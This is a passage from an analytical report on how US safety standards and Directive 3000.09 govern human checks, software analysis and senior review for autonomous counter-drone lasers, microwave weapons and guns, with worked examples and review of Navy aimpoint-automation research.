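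A human check reduces the required analysis most for critical mishaps, where the programme no longer has to analyse the design or the code. If the software could kill someone, the check removes only the analysis of the code. A programme manager who wanted to save on engineering would therefore gain least from a human check where the possible harm is very small or very large.

A human check justifies control category 3 only if someone must complete the firing command and the system has redundant, independent ways of dealing with each hazardous fault in time. On a strict reading, an operator who only confirms the targeting software's own symbol would not justify category 3, and the index might not fall.

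Supervision has less effect on the index. At best it moves the software from control category 1 to 2, which changes the index only for critical mishaps, from 1 to a less stringent 2. If a mishap could kill someone, the index stays at 1. Even this change requires that the supervisor have enough time to intervene, which a laser that burns through a drone in three seconds may not allow.

The safeguard in control category 2 can be a device instead of a person. An independent circuit that cuts the laser beam in a fraction of a second could justify this category even if the operator is too slow. For a microwave weapon, the safeguard must act before the pulse.

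The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk. Removing the hazard through design comes first, followed by changing the design to reduce the risk, adding engineered safety features, and installing warning devices. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone if the worst mishap is catastrophic or critical. Under this ranking, the base should try to make the laser unable to fire at the landing path before it relies on an instruction to operators.

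### Who may accept the remaining risk

After the analysis and testing, the engineers combine the severity of a mishap with its probability to rate the remaining risk as high, serious, medium or low. Someone must formally accept each risk before the weapon exposes people or property to it. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) specifies who may do this.

| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? | Index whose unfinished tasks count as this risk |
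|---|---|---|---|
| High | The acquisition chief of the service or agency, or of the whole department | Yes | 1 |
| Serious | An official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees several programmes | Yes | 2 |
| Medium | The manager of the programme | No | 3 |
| Low | The manager of the programme | No | 4 |

The Pentagon's later *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives new "portfolio acquisition executives" more control over programmes, so some of these titles may have changed.

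The last column applies when a programme leaves the required tasks unfinished. A programme that doesn't complete the work for index 1 must record a high risk, and its manager must either pay for the missing work or ask the acquisition chief to accept the risk. At index 4, a manager could skip the testing, record a low risk and accept it personally.

Even if a laser and a gun could both kill someone, the laser can have an advantage if it is less likely to do so. In an invented example, the gun has a one-in-200 chance of killing a bystander in a year, and the laser has a one-in-1,600 chance. On the standard's example scale, the gun's probability is "occasional" and the laser's is "remote". For a catastrophic mishap, the gun's risk is therefore high and the laser's is serious, so a less senior official can accept the laser's risk.

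The scale is coarse, however. "Remote" runs from just under one in 1,000 down to one in a million, so a laser with a one in 900,000 chance would get the same rating as one with a one in 1,600 chance. The rating also depends on the unit used. If the gun fires 20 times a year, its chance of killing someone is about one in 4,000 per shot, which also counts as remote. Programmes must document the numerical definitions they use, but the example scale is optional.

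Showing that a probability is low can take many trials. AeroVironment's thousand engagements without an incident are consistent with an incident rate of up to three per thousand, which falls in the "occasional" range. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 engagements without an incident. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million.

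An optional appendix suggests rating the risk of a software defect by counting the remaining safeguards. If the defect could lead to a catastrophic or critical mishap and no independent interlock remains, the risk is high. With one interlock or human action left, it is serious; with two, medium; and with three, low. This method is easy to apply, but it counts an operator who catches 80% of mistakes the same as one who approves everything.

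People outside the base have little say in whether a risk is accepted. The users' representative normally speaks for the forces that will operate the weapon, not for the hobbyist or the villagers beyond the fence. Officials may consider those people's interests but don't need their agreement. If experience later shows that a risk is higher than the programme thought, the programme needs an official to accept the revised risk. An incident like the shooting-down of the border agency's drone near El Paso could provide such evidence.

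### What the worst case hides

The severity categories do not distinguish between disasters of different sizes. The 290 deaths on Iran Air Flight 655 and a single death caused by a falling drone both count as catastrophic. The base's own calculation can give the airliner a much larger *M*, but the matrix gives both the same index.

How engineers describe a hazard can also change its index. Suppose friendly drones cost $50,000 each and nobody is at risk from the wreckage. If the hazard is one wrong shot by a laser in control category 1, the severity is negligible and the index is 4. But a mishap can be a series of events. If a fault brings down 40 drones, the loss is $2 million, so the severity is critical and the index is 1. An independent mechanism that stopped the laser after five shots would limit the loss to $250,000, making the severity marginal and the index 3. A safety team that considered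 only individual shots would therefore demand too little analysis.

The matrix leaves out probability because, according to the Department of Defense, engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software the way they estimate that of hardware. It also leaves out *L*, the loss if a hostile drone gets through, so the index cannot show whether autonomy is worth its risks. According to an appendix, a low index number means that a design's software needs more analysis and testing, not that the design is unacceptable. A programme could complete every task for index 1 and let the laser fire on its own near an airport, provided the right official accepted the remaining risk and the weapon passed its other reviews.

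Knowing the amount of work required is also little help in deciding how to make a weapon safer. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard for giving little detail on which measures suit each level of risk, and proposes using a car industry safety standard alongside it.

Software that learns from examples is harder to fit into the procedure. An engineer can find the line in a conventional program that blocks a shot when an aircraft is too close. But the behaviour of a neural network that recognises drones depends on a very large number of values set during training. By reading its code, an engineer can confirm that the calculation runs correctly, but not whether the network will mistake a small helicopter for a drone. Adding a human check does not avoid the problem, because index 2 still requires an analysis of the design.

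Testing can fill part of the gap. If the network correctly rejects 3,000 independent pictures of crewed aircraft, its error rate for such pictures is probably below one in 1,000. That result is much weaker evidence of how the network would handle an unfamiliar aircraft in fog. The directive makes a senior Department of Defense official responsible for overseeing the development of new verification methods and of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability in autonomous functions. This suggests that in 2023 the department considered its existing methods insufficient.

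## Automation inside a laser or microwave engagement

A neural network can recognise a drone, but a laser engagement involves several other tasks. After the decision to attack, a person or a computer must work out which way the drone is facing, choose a spot to heat, hold the beam there and decide when to stop. These tasks need speed and steady aim more than judgement, so a military can automate them and still leave the decision to attack to a person.

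### A laser engagement step by step

*NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers* (Linehan, 2025) describes how a US Navy operator does these jobs by hand. Radar detects the drone and passes its position to the laser. The operator finds the drone with a wide-angle infrared camera and then with the laser's telescope, whose fast-steering mirrors keep the drone in view. The operator compares the picture with reference images to identify the type of drone and its weak spots, or aimpoints. The operator also judges the drone's pose (its orientation relative to the laser), then points the beam and fires.

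Radar detects the drone quickly but does not locate it precisely enough for the telescope. A one-degree error amounts to 70 metres at four kilometres, and the telescope covers only a small patch of sky. A wide-angle camera therefore passes the target from the radar to the telescope. If this handover fails, the weapon loses time or locks onto a bird.

A person may need several seconds to identify the type of drone from a clear picture, and longer in haze. Software can classify many pictures a second. Misidentifying the type leads to the wrong aimpoint, so the beam takes longer to work, but mistaking a friendly drone for a hostile one is much worse.

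People can usually see roughly which way a drone is pointing, but their estimate goes out of date as the drone turns. An error in pose or aimpoint mostly wastes beam time. The laser may heat a thick part of the wing instead of the fuel tank, or partly miss and send more light into the sky behind the drone.

People react too slowly to hold a laser beam on a fast-moving drone by hand. A drone crossing at 40 metres a second moves ten metres in the roughly quarter of a second a person takes to react. The mirrors therefore follow the drone automatically, and the operator only has to keep the beam on the chosen spot as the drone turns. Even this is hard, because if a large drone turns at ten degrees a second, a spot five metres from its centre moves about 22 centimetres before the operator reacts, more than four times the width of a five-centimetre beam. A beam that wanders over a circle twice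 its own width spreads its energy over four times the area, so a burn that would take three seconds takes at least 12.

The operator or the software then has to judge whether the drone is disabled. A person watching through the telescope can see a wing break off within a second or two, but damage to a camera or a control cable may not show. Stopping the beam too early lets the drone fly on, and stopping too late leaves less time for the next target. The destroyer *USS Preble* used its HELIOS laser against four drones in a test, but TWZ's *USS Preble Used HELIOS Laser To Zap Four Drones In Expanding Testing* lists the time per drone and the time to switch between drones among the open questions.

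### Training software to aim

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have worked with the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and Boeing to automate classifying targets, estimating their pose, and choosing and holding an aimpoint. They want the operator to oversee the tracker instead of controlling it by hand.

Training the software requires pictures of drones whose exact pose is known. The researchers put a small titanium model of a Reaper, a large American military drone, in a box of mirrors and lenses that makes it look full-sized and several kilometres away. Motors tilt the model about three axes, so its exact angles are known for every picture. According to Linehan, the team took 77,077 infrared pictures of the model, and Lockheed Martin generated another 100,000 by computer. The team trained networks on the synthetic pictures, the real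 ones or both, and the network trained only on real pictures made the smallest errors. This is unsurprising if the test pictures also came from the box, since they would have closely resembled the training pictures.

Linehan gives no error figure, but an earlier experiment at the school gives a rough idea of its size. After training on 1,684 pictures from the testbed, a network estimated the drone's pose in 421 others with typical errors of 6.5 degrees in pitch, 2.7 in roll and 2.5 in yaw. A filter that combined each estimate with a prediction of the drone's rotation cut the errors to between 1.2 and 1.5 degrees. For a spot five metres from the centre of a Reaper, an error of 6.5 degrees can move the aim by 57 centimetres, while an error of 1.4 degrees can move it by 12 centimetres. On a small quadcopter with 20-centimetre arms, even the larger error moves the aim by about two centimetres.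 The filter also requires the drone's rotation rate, which is easier to obtain when the experimenters control the motors.

Several master's theses from the school show the difficulty of estimating a target's orientation from images. Heath (2022), in *TARGET POSE ESTIMATION VIA DEEP LEARNING FOR MILITARY SYSTEMS*, used a network to find recognisable points on the target in pictures with simulated turbulence and backgrounds. The software then calculated which orientation would put those points where they appeared and used it to derive an aimpoint. This works less well when the drone looks the same from two sides. Nwokogba (2023), in *TARGET POSE ESTIMATION USING DEEP LEARNING*, trained a network on pictures of six types of drone and found that it still often confused left and right. Gaines (2024), in *UTILIZING THE HRNET ALGORITHM FOR AIMPOINT SELECTION AND POSE ESTIMATION*, located the points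 accurately but still mixed up the wings when estimating the pose. Filtering the results helped significantly.

Software that confuses a target's left and right wings does little harm if the aimpoint is the nose. If the aimpoint is on one wing and the software repeatedly switches between the two, the beam may jump from side to side and heat neither wing enough to damage it.

A distant drone also appears as a silhouette, which can look the same whether the drone is approaching or flying away. The researchers resolve this ambiguity with radar, which shows the direction of travel. In training, however, they simulated the radar signal from the drone model's known angles, so the network received cleaner data than a real radar would provide. Direction of travel is also a poor guide to the pose of a quadcopter, which can hover or fly sideways.

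To tell when the network's estimates are unreliable, Hooker (2024), in *DEEP LEARNING MODEL UNCERTAINTY ESTIMATION USING MONTE CARLO DROPOUT*, ran each picture through the network several times with different parts randomly switched off, and measured how much the estimates varied. Larger variation tended to go with larger errors, so Hooker proposed a limit above which users should not trust the estimate. The base could use such a limit to hand doubtful cases to the operator, though it would miss cases where the network gives the same wrong estimate every time.

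The work Linehan describes took place indoors, with one type of drone and without firing a laser. The team had given its software to Dahlgren, which was running it in a real tracking system and planned a 2025 demonstration that might not involve firing a laser either. Brij Agrawal, who leads the research, told Linehan that training on clean pictures alone does not work and that the software needs examples with different backgrounds, sunlight and turbulence. *Application of AI for Automatic Aimpoint Selection for HEL* (Agrawal, 2025) still lists better reliability and accuracy as the project's aim.

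Linehan suggests that such software could also speed up telling friend from foe, but this is doubtful. The network was trained to recognise Reapers, which the US military itself flies, so even perfect recognition would not establish whether to attack one.

### A decision aid for laser operators

The Navy's Dahlgren laboratory in Virginia has also studied how sailors work with advisory software, in an experiment with a simulated aid that suggested the best aimpoint and the next step in the engagement (NSWC Dahlgren Division, 2021). Twenty-six service members took part, 10 in the laboratory and 16 remotely. According to the laboratory's announcement, they responded faster, chose aimpoints more accurately and reported less stress with the aid. The announcement gives no figures for these improvements, and the aid's designers also evaluated it.

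Tyler Ferro, the engineer in charge, worried that sailors would discard an aid they didn't trust, so his team based the simulated aid's accuracy on research into the point at which people start or stop trusting self-driving cars. He also wanted to keep sailors from relying on the aid so much that they couldn't cope if it failed. His solution was for the person and the machine to work as a team.

Excessive trust is the harder problem for a human check, and the experiment left much of it untested. The team's list of future tests includes a wider range of accuracy, unreasonable advice, a display of the aid's confidence, and a quick way to accept advice when the aid is confident. Quick acceptance would save seconds but could lead sailors to approve advice without checking it. That may be acceptable for aimpoints, where a mistake usually wastes only beam time. But if the same screen also labels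 drones as hostile, sailors who have learned to rely on its aimpoints may accept its labels just as readily.

### How many drones get through

How much a human check delays an engagement depends on how slow the other steps are. This example uses the 20 hostile drones from the earlier raid and leaves out the false alarms for now. Radar detects the drones four kilometres away, and they all fly at 40 metres a second. The laser can destroy them within three kilometres, and the defenders want them down before they come within 400 metres, so that the wreckage lands outside the base. The laser therefore has 65 seconds to work, starting 25 seconds after detection.

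Each drone needs three seconds of beam, plus two seconds to judge the kill and swing to the next. A human check takes ten seconds, but a separate person does it, starting at detection and continuing while the laser fires. If the laser operator has to work out the pose and aimpoint by hand, that adds eight seconds per drone, during which the laser can't fire at anything else. All these times are assumptions. The last column of the table shows the results for a stronger laser that needs only one second of beam per drone.

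| Arrangement | Drones that get through, three-second beam | Drones that get through, one-second beam |
|---|---|---|
| Manual aiming, one person checking | 15 | 15 |
| Automatic aiming, one person checking | 12 | 12 |
| Automatic aiming, two people checking | 7 | 4 |
| Automatic aiming, no check | 7 | 0 |

With manual aiming, dropping the check would save no time, because the laser operator is slower than the person checking. Once aiming is automatic, a single checker becomes the bottleneck, and five drones that the three-second laser could have stopped get through. Those five are a quarter of the raid, far above the 4.6% at which the check stops being worthwhile when the laser puts only hobby drones at risk. But a second checker would remove the whole delay, as would a better display that cut the check to about six and a half seconds.

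The stronger laser could stop all 20 drones on its own, but even two people checking targets can't keep up with it. As beam power improves, a human check therefore limits the laser more, unless the base also adds people or makes the check faster. Fog makes the check matter less. If it doubles the beam time from three seconds to six, 12 drones get through with or without one person checking targets.

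Even without a check, taking one extra second to judge each kill would let three more drones past the three-second laser. False alarms also use up beam time. If two harmless aircraft are mixed in with the 20 drones, an unchecked laser that engages 13 objects at random will on average spend about one engagement on a harmless aircraft.

### Choosing between the laser and an interceptor

As the Pentagon's principal director for directed energy, Frank Peterkin expected commanders to face "uncomfortable choices" with lasers, DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon’s directed energy guru sees ‘uncomfortable choices’ ahead for military commanders*. He said a commander would normally fire a missile at a threat while it was still relatively far away. With a laser available, the commander may have to save the missile for a threat that only a missile can stop, and trust the laser to work at closer range.

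To make that choice, the command system has to identify the target, or at least its general class, and determine where it is going and when it will arrive. It also has to determine how the laser would affect such a target and whether there is enough time to produce that effect. Peterkin considered this early part of the decision one of the biggest challenges. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School have designed a concept for a decision aid that would help, according to The National Interest's *How Artificial Intelligence Enables Lasers to be Weapons of the Future*.

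The choice is fairly easy against slow drones. Assume that an interceptor takes three seconds to launch, averages 500 metres a second and cannot hit anything closer than one kilometre. If a drone approaches at 40 metres a second, the commander can wait 45 seconds after it comes within the laser's three-kilometre range before ordering a launch. That is enough time for six attempts with the laser if each takes seven seconds, including the time to judge the result.

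A cruise missile travelling at 250 metres a second leaves the commander only three seconds to order the interceptor or give up that option. This deadline falls four seconds before the commander can know whether the laser's first attempt has worked. A three-second human check before firing the laser would use up the whole margin.

The commander could use both weapons at once. Suppose the laser stops 80% of cruise missiles, an interceptor stops 90%, and their failures are independent. Of ten missiles, an average of two would get past the laser alone, one past the interceptors alone, and 0.2 past both. Adding interceptors to the laser would therefore use ten interceptors to stop 1.8 more missiles. The decision is easy with a full magazine but becomes hard if another 40 missiles may be on the way.

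A computer can make such comparisons faster than a commander, but only if testers have measured how well the laser works against that target in that weather. Without those measurements, an automated choice of weapon would depend on a guess hidden in the software. Peterkin's roadmap had lasers taking on cruise missiles between 2025 and 2030, which he said would require more power and slightly better beam control.

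### Approving an area for a microwave weapon

Detection and classification for a high-power microwave weapon work much as they do for a laser. The operator or the software then chooses a direction, a power level and a moment to fire, with no need to determine the target's pose, pick an aimpoint or hold the beam on a particular spot. Every object inside the beam receives the pulse, so the operator can only approve or reject the whole group.

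The antenna assumed earlier, which concentrates power a thousandfold, produces a beam about 125 metres wide at one kilometre. If the raid's 22 objects are spread out so that each occupies a patch of sky 40 metres square, the beam covers about eight at a time, and three beam positions cover them all. At ten seconds per position, one operator can approve all three in 30 seconds, which leaves 45 seconds before the drones come within a kilometre. The same operator could check only seven or eight objects individually in the full 75 seconds. So against a single swarm, lack of time is a weaker reason to drop the human check for a microwave weapon than for a laser. This advantage shrinks as the drones approach, because at 500 metres the beam covers only two of them.

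The check itself is harder with a microwave weapon, however. A laser operator confirms that one object is hostile, but a microwave operator also has to confirm that nothing else in the beam needs protecting. If two of the 22 objects are harmless, a beam that covers eight at random has a 61% chance of including at least one of them. Rejecting that shot protects the harmless aircraft but spares up to seven hostile drones. On the values used earlier, stopping seven hostile drones, worth 700 in total, justifies losing a hobby drone worth 50 but not a crewed helicopter worth 2,000. A friendly drone may fly among the hostile ones for only a few seconds, so waiting can be better than either firing or rejecting the shot.

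Under the Pentagon's directive, a microwave weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator approves firing on a particular formation of drones, but autonomous if the operator approves a sector of sky for the next ten minutes and lets the weapon fire at whatever enters. Approving a sector is convenient against repeated attacks, but the weapon could fire on a friendly drone that enters during that time.

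*Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) describes how deep learning could analyse a swarm's pattern in real time and adjust a microwave weapon's power and range accordingly. These adjustments can undermine an approval the operator has already given. Doubling the weapon's reach takes four times the power, and also doubles how far behind the swarm the field exceeds a given strength. The operator's approval should therefore include a maximum power as well as a direction.

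The effect of a microwave pulse is hard to judge because it leaves no visible hole. Radar can show that a drone is falling, but a drone that keeps flying straight may have lost its controls or may be unharmed. Each repeated pulse again exposes anything else in the beam, including any aircraft that may have flown into it since the first pulse. Even so, the low cost of a pulse makes it tempting to keep firing until everything falls.

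Microwave weapons are also harder for outsiders to study. Peterkin said the Pentagon talks about them less than it does about lasers, and mentioned different classification hurdles.

### Who fires the laser now

In the typical engagement that Linehan describes on the Navy's website, a person fires the laser. The planned demonstration of the new tracking software would have moved the operator "on the loop", but only for tracking. A system can use a computer to find and hold the aimpoint and still require a person to press the button.

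AeroVironment's LOCUST laser works similarly. Westman (2026), in *Demystifying Directed Energy Starts at the Trigger*, writes that a person operates the weapon with a game controller and pulls the trigger, while software guides their aim until it snaps to the target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shot down a drone with LOCUST at White Sands within minutes of a brief introduction. In October 2025, the US Navy tested a version borrowed from the Army aboard the aircraft carrier *USS George H.W. Bush*. Westman says sailors there hit every target after less than an hour of training. Roaten, in *US Navy tests containerised directed energy weapon*, gives the number of targets as 17, also relying on the company's account.

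If these accounts are right, aiming a laser now takes very little skill, and the operator's main job is to decide whether to shoot. Neither event tested that decision, because the drones were targets supplied by the organisers. An hour of training may be enough for a sailor to hit 17 drones, but it would not teach the sailor to recognise a friendly drone returning with a broken radio.

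## Review rules that depend on force and target

Software already does most of the aiming for a laser such as LOCUST, so letting it fire without a trigger pull might take only a small software change. In the US military, three senior officials may have to approve that change, and the weapon may then need a further round of approval before it enters service. Whether a weapon is exempt depends mainly on what it attacks, what it defends and whether an operator can stop it. The kind of force it uses matters for only one of the exemptions.

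### Which weapons need a senior review

Directive 3000.09 contains a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs a senior review. Under the rules of the Department of Defense, a weapon can skip the review if it closely resembles one that has already passed, or if it falls under one of four exemptions:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons.** The weapon has no mode in which it is supposed to work autonomously.
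- **Defence of people.** An operator supervises the weapon, which attacks materiel targets to defend a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- **Defence of uncrewed vehicles.** An operator supervises the weapon, which attacks materiel targets to defend drones or other uncrewed vehicles on operations.
- **Non-lethal force.** The weapon applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets. No operator has to supervise it.

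The exemption for defending people has no condition about the kind of force, so it covers all three of the base's weapons equally. It also has no condition about the surroundings, so a supervised gun beside a village is as exempt as one on a ship in the open ocean, even though missed rounds are far more likely to hurt someone near the village.

Its other conditions are open to interpretation because the directive does not define "local", "time-critical" or "saturation". Twenty drones heading for the runway would surely qualify as a saturation attack, since they could overwhelm a single operator. A lone quadcopter that hovers over the fence and takes pictures may not be attacking at all. The unidentified drones over Barksdale in March 2026 came in large numbers, but that alone does not make their flights an attack. On a strict reading, a base would need a senior review before letting a supervised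 weapon shoot down such drones on its own.

Restricting the exemption to materiel targets stops an exempt weapon from selecting people, but a crewed bomber still counts as materiel. Patriot and Aegis can engage crewed aircraft in their automatic modes, and the exemption allows this. The exemption therefore does little to prevent the worst mistake in the base's calculation, shooting down a crewed aircraft. A rule that exempted only weapons physically unable to attack anything larger than a small drone would address it directly.

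The condition about time-critical or saturation attacks applies to weapons that defend people but not to those that defend uncrewed vehicles. Read literally, the directive exempts a supervised gun protecting a robot boat from the review in circumstances where it would not exempt the same gun protecting a crewed ship. It gives no reason for the difference.

An exemption also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. If a regional commander wants to use the base's laser to hunt parked drones on enemy territory, the exemption for local defence no longer applies, and the commander needs specific approval. A programme that adds an autonomous mode to an older, hand-operated weapon must also go through the flow chart.

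Exempt weapons still need a legal review, realistic testing, safety work under Military Standard 882E and approval through the ordinary purchasing process. Programmes are also supposed to document why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on doubtful cases, but only if the service or agency responsible for the weapon asks for its advice. The organisation that wants the weapon can therefore decide, without outside agreement, that no senior review is necessary.

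### What the officials check

If the base wants its laser to select and burn drones with no operator watching, the laser needs the full review because none of the exemptions applies. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Any one of the three officials can block the weapon at either stage.

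| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
| Limits on the attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for them | No separate item |
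| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers can correct its software quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have suitable training and displays they can understand |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans follow the department's AI principles | Use follows those principles |
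| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The full legal review is complete |

Two checks on this list concern side effects. The officials must verify that the laser's targeting logic and planned use account for risks to non-targets, which would include a pilot behind the drone, and that testing matches the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A weapon that can do little harm may therefore pass with less testing, much as it would under the safety standard. The directive gives no figure for either check, such as a maximum number of wrong engagements per thousand.

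No item on the list covers the military benefit, *L* in the base's calculation. Officials may well discuss it, but under the list they can approve a safe weapon that nobody needs, and they have no guidance on how much extra risk to accept for one that is badly needed. Scharre's proposal is more demanding because it made the strength of the military need part of the test.

In a major programme, formal development begins only at the milestone where the department commits to engineering the product. In other programmes it begins after a preliminary design review, so much of the design may exist before the officials first see it. Fielding includes any prototype that enters operational use, which matters for directed energy because many American lasers are still prototypes. The LOCUST trial aboard USS *George H.W. Bush* would not count as fielding if it was only a test, but keeping the laser aboard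 to defend the ship would.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the responsible officials requests it. The services must still carry out a separate legal review.

### What an operator has to be able to stop

Two of the exemptions depend on an operator supervising the weapon. The directive's definition of supervision requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has malfunctioned. It does not specify a reaction time or how much damage is unacceptable.

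Whether a stop button counts as supervision therefore depends on how fast the weapon does harm, how quickly the operator can notice and react, and how much harm the authorities will tolerate. Suppose the base regards a total loss of 1,000 on the scale used earlier as unacceptable, and a fault again makes its weapons attack friendly drones, each worth 50.

The gun runs out of ammunition after causing a loss of 900, so it cannot reach the limit however slowly the operator reacts. The laser causes a loss of 55 per engagement and fires 20 times a minute, so it passes the limit on its 19th engagement, a little under a minute after the fault begins. If the operator takes two minutes to react, as in the earlier example, only the gun meets the definition. The laser, although gentler, would then lose its exemption unless its designers made it pause after a few shots.

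Crewed aircraft make the definition harder to satisfy. If shooting one down counts as a loss of 2,000, a single wrong engagement exceeds the limit, so the operator has to intervene before the first shot does its damage. With the laser, the operator has perhaps three seconds to do so. With the microwave weapon, there is no time to intervene once the pulse has left the antenna, so the operator would have to recognize the mistake before the weapon fires. For drones, an operator can limit the harm by stopping the microwave weapon between pulses. If each pulse hits eight friendly drones and the weapon needs five seconds to aim at the next group, the loss passes 1,000 with the third pulse, ten seconds after the first.

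These figures depend on the invented limit of 1,000. An official who tolerated 3,000 would conclude that an operator with a two-minute reaction time could supervise the laser. The category looks technical, but its definition includes a judgement about risk that determines whether anyone senior reviews the weapon. It would help if programmes had to publish the limit they used, or at least state it in the document they use to claim the exemption.

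The definition also describes what designers must make possible, not what operators manage in practice. The exemption applies during saturation attacks, when supervision is most difficult because the operator who is supposed to notice a mistake may have 20 other drones to watch.

### Can a beam be non-lethal?

If a directed energy weapon qualified as non-lethal and non-kinetic, the base could let it select materiel targets without supervision or a senior review. Directive 3000.09 defines neither term, but for "non-lethal" it refers to Directive 3000.03E, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013). No official source appears to settle how the exemption applies to lasers and microwave weapons, so what follows is an interpretation of the two directives.

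Under Directive 3000.03E, non-lethal weapons disable people or equipment immediately while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and undesired damage. They use "means other than gross physical destruction", and their intended effects are reversible, meaning that the target can return to working as it did before. Reversibility is usually measured by the time and effort this takes. The policy accepts that such weapons may sometimes kill.

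A laser that melts a drone's wing or sets fire to its battery is probably non-kinetic, because no projectile or blast strikes the drone. But the exemption also requires the force to be non-lethal, and this laser physically destroys its target, with damage that is not intended to be reversible. Such a laser therefore almost certainly needs a senior review if it operates without supervision.

A low-power laser that only dazzles a drone's camera has a much better claim to an exemption. The camera may recover in seconds, and the drone may fly home. But the test in the flow chart is whether the weapon applies *only* non-lethal, non-kinetic force. If the same laser can burn through a wing at a higher setting, the low setting probably won't exempt it unless something in the design separates the two settings.

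The microwave weapon is the hardest case. In its favour, a pulse that upsets a flight computer does not break the drone apart, and the computer may work again after a restart. Even if the drone is wrecked when it lands, the fall causes that damage, not the pulse. The policy also tells developers to minimise undesired damage, and the base's defenders may not consider the destruction of an enemy drone undesired.

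However, the designers know that a drone without a working flight computer will usually crash, so it is hard to call the effect reversible. Directive 3000.03E mentions stopping and diverting "vehicles and vessels", which can come to rest safely when their engines stop, but gives no example involving aircraft. A microwave weapon fits the description well when it stalls a speedboat, badly when it drops a quadcopter from 100 metres, and worse still when it burns out the quadcopter's chips.

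The second reading is more convincing for flying drones, though a programme office could defend the first. Only the first would let a microwave weapon engage drones with nobody watching.

### The exclusion for electronic warfare

Directive 3000.03E does not apply to certain kinds of electronic warfare (the military use of electromagnetic energy), including jamming, interference, deception, and infrared and radio-frequency countermeasures. The exclusion does not name directed energy, but it refers to the 2007 joint doctrine on electronic warfare, *JP 3-13.1*, which makes it less clear whether directed energy is excluded.

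That doctrine counts lasers and radio-frequency weapons as "electronic attack", one of the three branches of electronic warfare. The Department of Defense's later *Electronic Warfare (EW) Policy* (2014) also includes directed energy in its definition. But the exclusion covers only specific capabilities, so it doesn't extend to every laser and microwave weapon. The 2007 doctrine lists directed energy separately from jamming and deception. Tatum (2019), in a briefing for a Pentagon information centre, likewise distinguishes microwave weapons from traditional jammers, and notes that they can attack targets with no radio antenna. The exclusion therefore probably covers a low-power laser that dazzles a missile's infrared seeker, as an infrared countermeasure, but not a microwave weapon that disrupts a drone's circuits through its seams.

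The exemption is unclear for a weapon that Directive 3000.03E excludes. It covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force used "in accordance with" that directive, which does not apply to the weapon. Other passages in Directive 3000.09 require compliance with the non-lethal policy "where applicable", but the exemption lacks those words. A strict reader could conclude that an automatic jammer does not qualify. A more sensible reading is that the non-lethal policy adds no conditions for the jammer, since few people would want to exempt a microwave weapon but require three senior officials to review a jammer.

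Electronic attack includes anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar and blow it up, so calling a weapon electronic attack does not show that it causes little damage.

More important for the base, a weapon's effects on its target are a poor guide to its effects on everyone else. *JP 3-13.1* warns that friendly electronic attack could deny essential services to local people and lead to deaths. A pulse that only restarts a drone's computer could also disrupt a landing aid or an infusion pump. The non-lethal policy requires designers to minimise undesired damage in the target area or environment and to study effects on people, which should catch some of these hazards. But the exemption removes both the supervisor and the senior officials' check on risks to non-targets, which leaves weak safeguards for a wide beam whose field remains strong for many kilometres.

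### The three weapons compared

The table applies the rules to the base's gun, to a laser that burns drones, and to a microwave weapon that disrupts their electronics. "Exempt" means only that the weapon does not need the senior review, and the supervised cases assume the operator can intervene in time.

| Use | Gun | Burning laser | Disrupting microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator selects each drone or group, and the weapon has no autonomous mode | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
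| The weapon selects drones under supervision during a mass attack on the base | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| The weapon selects drones under supervision when they are only watching the base | Review | Review | Unclear, probably review |
| The weapon selects drones without supervision | Review | Review | Unclear, probably review |
| The weapon selects people, with or without supervision | Review | Review | Review |

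Replacing the gun with the burning laser does not change the result in any row. For the base's main task, stopping a mass attack, the gun is already exempt if an operator supervises it properly, so a weapon with smaller side effects gains no advantage. Under the rules, a gentler weapon has an advantage only if its force qualifies as non-lethal and its targets are materiel.

An exemption from senior review also doesn't determine how the base should use the weapon. The commander must still obey the law of war, the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules, so an exempt supervised laser may still be a bad choice near an airport.

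### What changed in 2023

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told reporters that it was a set of fairly minor clarifications and "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. The new text did add the working group, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Some of the smaller changes between the 2012 and 2023 versions matter for directed energy. The 2012 version had three exemptions and lacked the one for defending uncrewed vehicles. It also gave some forms of electronic attack as an example of non-lethal, non-kinetic force, but the 2023 version removed that example. Supporters of microwave weapons could have cited it because military doctrine defines electronic attack broadly, although the 2012 version didn't specify which forms it meant.

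The exemption for defending people now also covers weapons that are networked to a base but located elsewhere. This makes sense for drone defence, since a laser several kilometres out can engage drones earlier. But the older automatic defences that Scharre described had operators close enough to disable them by hand. If an operator depends on a network link to stop a distant laser, the failure that makes the laser malfunction may also cut that link.

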